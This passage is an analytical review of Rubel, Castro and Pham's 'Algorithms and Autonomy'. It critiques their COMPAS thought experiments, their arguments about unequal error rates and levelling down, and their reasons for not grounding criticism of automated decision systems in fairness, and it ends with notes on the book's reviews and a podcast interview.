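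They then compare SIMPLE COMPAS with EVEN COMPAS, which also has a high-risk group in which 80% reoffend and a low-risk group in which 20% do, but each group is half Black and half White. EVEN COMPAS misclassifies everyone at the rate SIMPLE COMPAS misclassifies Black defendants. The authors say the only difference between the cases is that the police do not discriminate in EVEN COMPAS. EVEN COMPAS is worse for White defendants and no better for Black defendants, yet only EVEN COMPAS seems acceptable. The authors think only the uneven burden in SIMPLE COMPAS can explain this.

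The comparison isolates the effect of unequal error rates less well than they suggest, because in EVEN COMPAS the police have also stopped discriminating. Anyone who thinks SIMPLE COMPAS is wrong because it passes on the effects of unjust policing will also prefer EVEN COMPAS, whether or not they think unequal error rates matter in themselves.

The White defendants have changed too. For 13.3% of them to be false positives, two thirds must be in the high-risk group, which means that 60% of all White defendants reoffend, compared with 40% in SIMPLE COMPAS. If the only change had been that the police searched Black citizens less often, we would expect recorded reoffending among Black defendants to fall towards the White rate. Everyone might then have had the lower error rate, and Black defendants would have gained without making anyone else worse off. To get the authors' version, the police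 would have to search White citizens as aggressively as they used to search Black citizens, or something else would have to raise the White rate.

SIMPLE COMPAS does not clearly pass on reliability either. It predicts arrests, and the authors stipulate that arrests are a distorted record of who uses drugs. A White drug user whom the police never search counts as someone who did not reoffend. Suppose 20 of the 100 low-risk White defendants are arrested again and another 10 commit offences that the police never notice. The tool then understates their real reoffending rate, which is 30%. A tool meant to predict crime can therefore be calibrated for arrests and still be biased. It is also doubtful that SIMPLE COMPAS passes on responsibility, since people who have more arrests because the police search them more are not responsible for the extra searches.

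A better test would keep the unequal error rates and remove the discrimination, and Chapter 3 contains a case that comes close. Rubel, Castro and Pham do not think COMPAS's use of Loomis's sex burdened him unfairly, because men commit certain crimes more often than women. But where men reoffend more, a calibrated tool will tend to label men who won't reoffend high-risk more often than women who won't. The authors accept this pattern here, though it is the same as in SIMPLE COMPAS, with men in the place of Black defendants.

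They can explain the difference by the fact that SIMPLE COMPAS adds to the disadvantage of people whom the police already single out, but not by error rates. This added disadvantage is one of their grounds for objecting to an uneven burden. So the example supports the claim that an institution should not use a tool that makes an existing injustice worse, which is narrower than the claim that burdens must be even. The narrower claim is also more plausible, and it fits the authors' remark that violating classification parity is one way a system *can* impose an undue burden.

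It also makes the argument less vulnerable to the problem of "levelling down", which means making some people worse off and nobody better off for the sake of equality. Derek Parfit used the idea against the view that inequality is bad in itself, since it is hard to see what is good about a change that benefits no one. Replacing SIMPLE COMPAS with EVEN COMPAS would be levelling down, but Rubel, Castro and Pham do not recommend it. They say only that people might have no complaint against EVEN COMPAS, which is compatible with thinking that a court that has to use SIMPLE COMPAS should make the consequences of a high score less severe for defendants, or that the city should reform its police.

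### Why the authors do not start from fairness

Rubel, Castro and Pham seldom use the word "fairness", although relative burden looks much like a fairness criterion. They agree that many automated decision systems are biased and unfair, and that this matters a great deal, but they give several reasons for not basing any of their main criticisms on it.

Rubel, Castro and Pham say that fairness is often the conclusion of an argument. Pointing out that a system treats two groups differently does not show that it wrongs anyone. A critic has to explain why the difference matters, and the charge of unfairness rests on that explanation. They add that a system everyone could reasonably endorse would be fair for that reason, so listing fairness among the conditions for endorsement would make their argument circular.

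This is a good reason to discuss stakes or responsibility before fairness, but not to prefer endorsement to fairness. Whether people could reasonably endorse a system also has to be argued for, and the answer depends on the same four criteria. Hill's complaint that autonomy adds little to those criteria applies here too.

Rubel, Castro and Pham also think the word "fairness" is ambiguous. Following the philosopher Brad Hooker, they distinguish formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of rules, from substantive fairness, which means satisfying the moral reasons that apply, such as what people deserve, need or have agreed to. (Castro uses the same distinction in his article "Just Machines".) Their example is a delicatessen that serves customers in the order of their numbered tickets. The staff can apply the rule without exception and still be unfair if tickets are easy to steal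 or some customers can't stand in line. The owner could add rules, such as letting people go first if they need to, but no set of rules can settle which reasons the rules ought to respect.

They then report Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument that each of the three main measures of fairness computer scientists use is inadequate, and that a tool can't always satisfy all three. The objection to classification parity is the one about deliberate misclassification. Another measure, anti-classification, forbids a tool to use protected characteristics such as race or sex, or close stand-ins for them. But a risk tool that ignores sex can overestimate the risk that women pose and encourage judges to sentence them too harshly. Rubel, Castro and Pham point out that this objection relies on a theory of punishment in which a sentence should depend partly on the chance of future crimes.

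Calibration can also hide discrimination. Suppose a bank judges applicants only by neighbourhood, and 20% of borrowers in one neighbourhood default whatever their race. The bank's score is calibrated there. But by ignoring income and credit history, the bank will turn away many reliable borrowers it could easily have identified. If most of them are Black, the bank may be ignoring that information on purpose.

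The authors conclude that no single measure of formal fairness can capture substantive fairness. They are probably right, but the meaning of "formal" shifts during their argument. COMPAS may already be formally fair in Hooker's sense, because it applies the same rules to every defendant. Calibration and classification parity are formal in the different sense that they are mathematical. Each is an attempt to state a substantive demand precisely, and someone who defends one of them is taking a position on which moral reasons matter. A conflict between two measures also does not show that both are only part of the truth, since one might be what fairness requires and the other a mistake. Ruling that out takes a separate argument against each measure, which the examples about women's risk scores and the bank begin to supply.

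Rubel, Castro and Pham also cite Reuben Binns's "Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy" for the point that philosophers have several conceptions of fairness, with different implications for algorithms. They cite Jonathan Herington's "Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World" for the point that a system can be fair in one setting and unfair in another. For example, a risk tool might fairly direct people to drug treatment, housing or job training. Rubel, Castro and Pham say that it would be substantively unfair for a court to use the same scores to punish, because people are not to blame for addiction, unemployment or insecure housing.

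That last example is a problem for the book's larger thesis, that an institution can wrong people without treating them unfairly. Loomis's best complaint in chapter 3 is that the court made a high-stakes decision using a tool that counted things he was not responsible for. The authors have now described this kind of complaint as one about substantive unfairness. So their thesis holds only if "unfair" means something narrower, such as treating one person or group worse than another without good reason.

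In that narrower sense they have a strong case, and it is a better reason for not starting from fairness than most of those they give. Measures that compare groups can't detect a wrong that falls on everyone equally. A school district that fired teachers by lottery would satisfy classification parity, since good teachers of every race would have the same chance of losing their jobs, but no teacher could reasonably endorse the lottery. Houston's refusal to correct errors would have been wrong even if the errors had been spread evenly. Checking a system only for bias will miss such wrongs, which can be found by asking the book's questions about reliability, responsibility and stakes.

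### Reviews and citations

Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo reviewed *Algorithms and Autonomy* in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* in 2022. Izaak de Rijcke reviewed it for the *Canadian Law Library Review*, and the publisher, Cambridge University Press, quotes his description of it as "a useful resource in furthering ideas and insights in a complex field". The publisher also counts 39 works that cite the book.

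Rubel also discussed the book on the podcast *New Books in Science, Technology, and Society* in March 2022. Its publisher, the New Books Network, introduced the interview by saying that the authors look for a philosophical basis for the "harms" that algorithms do to teachers and defendants. This description leaves out the wrongs that cause no harm, which the *Loomis* puzzle is about.
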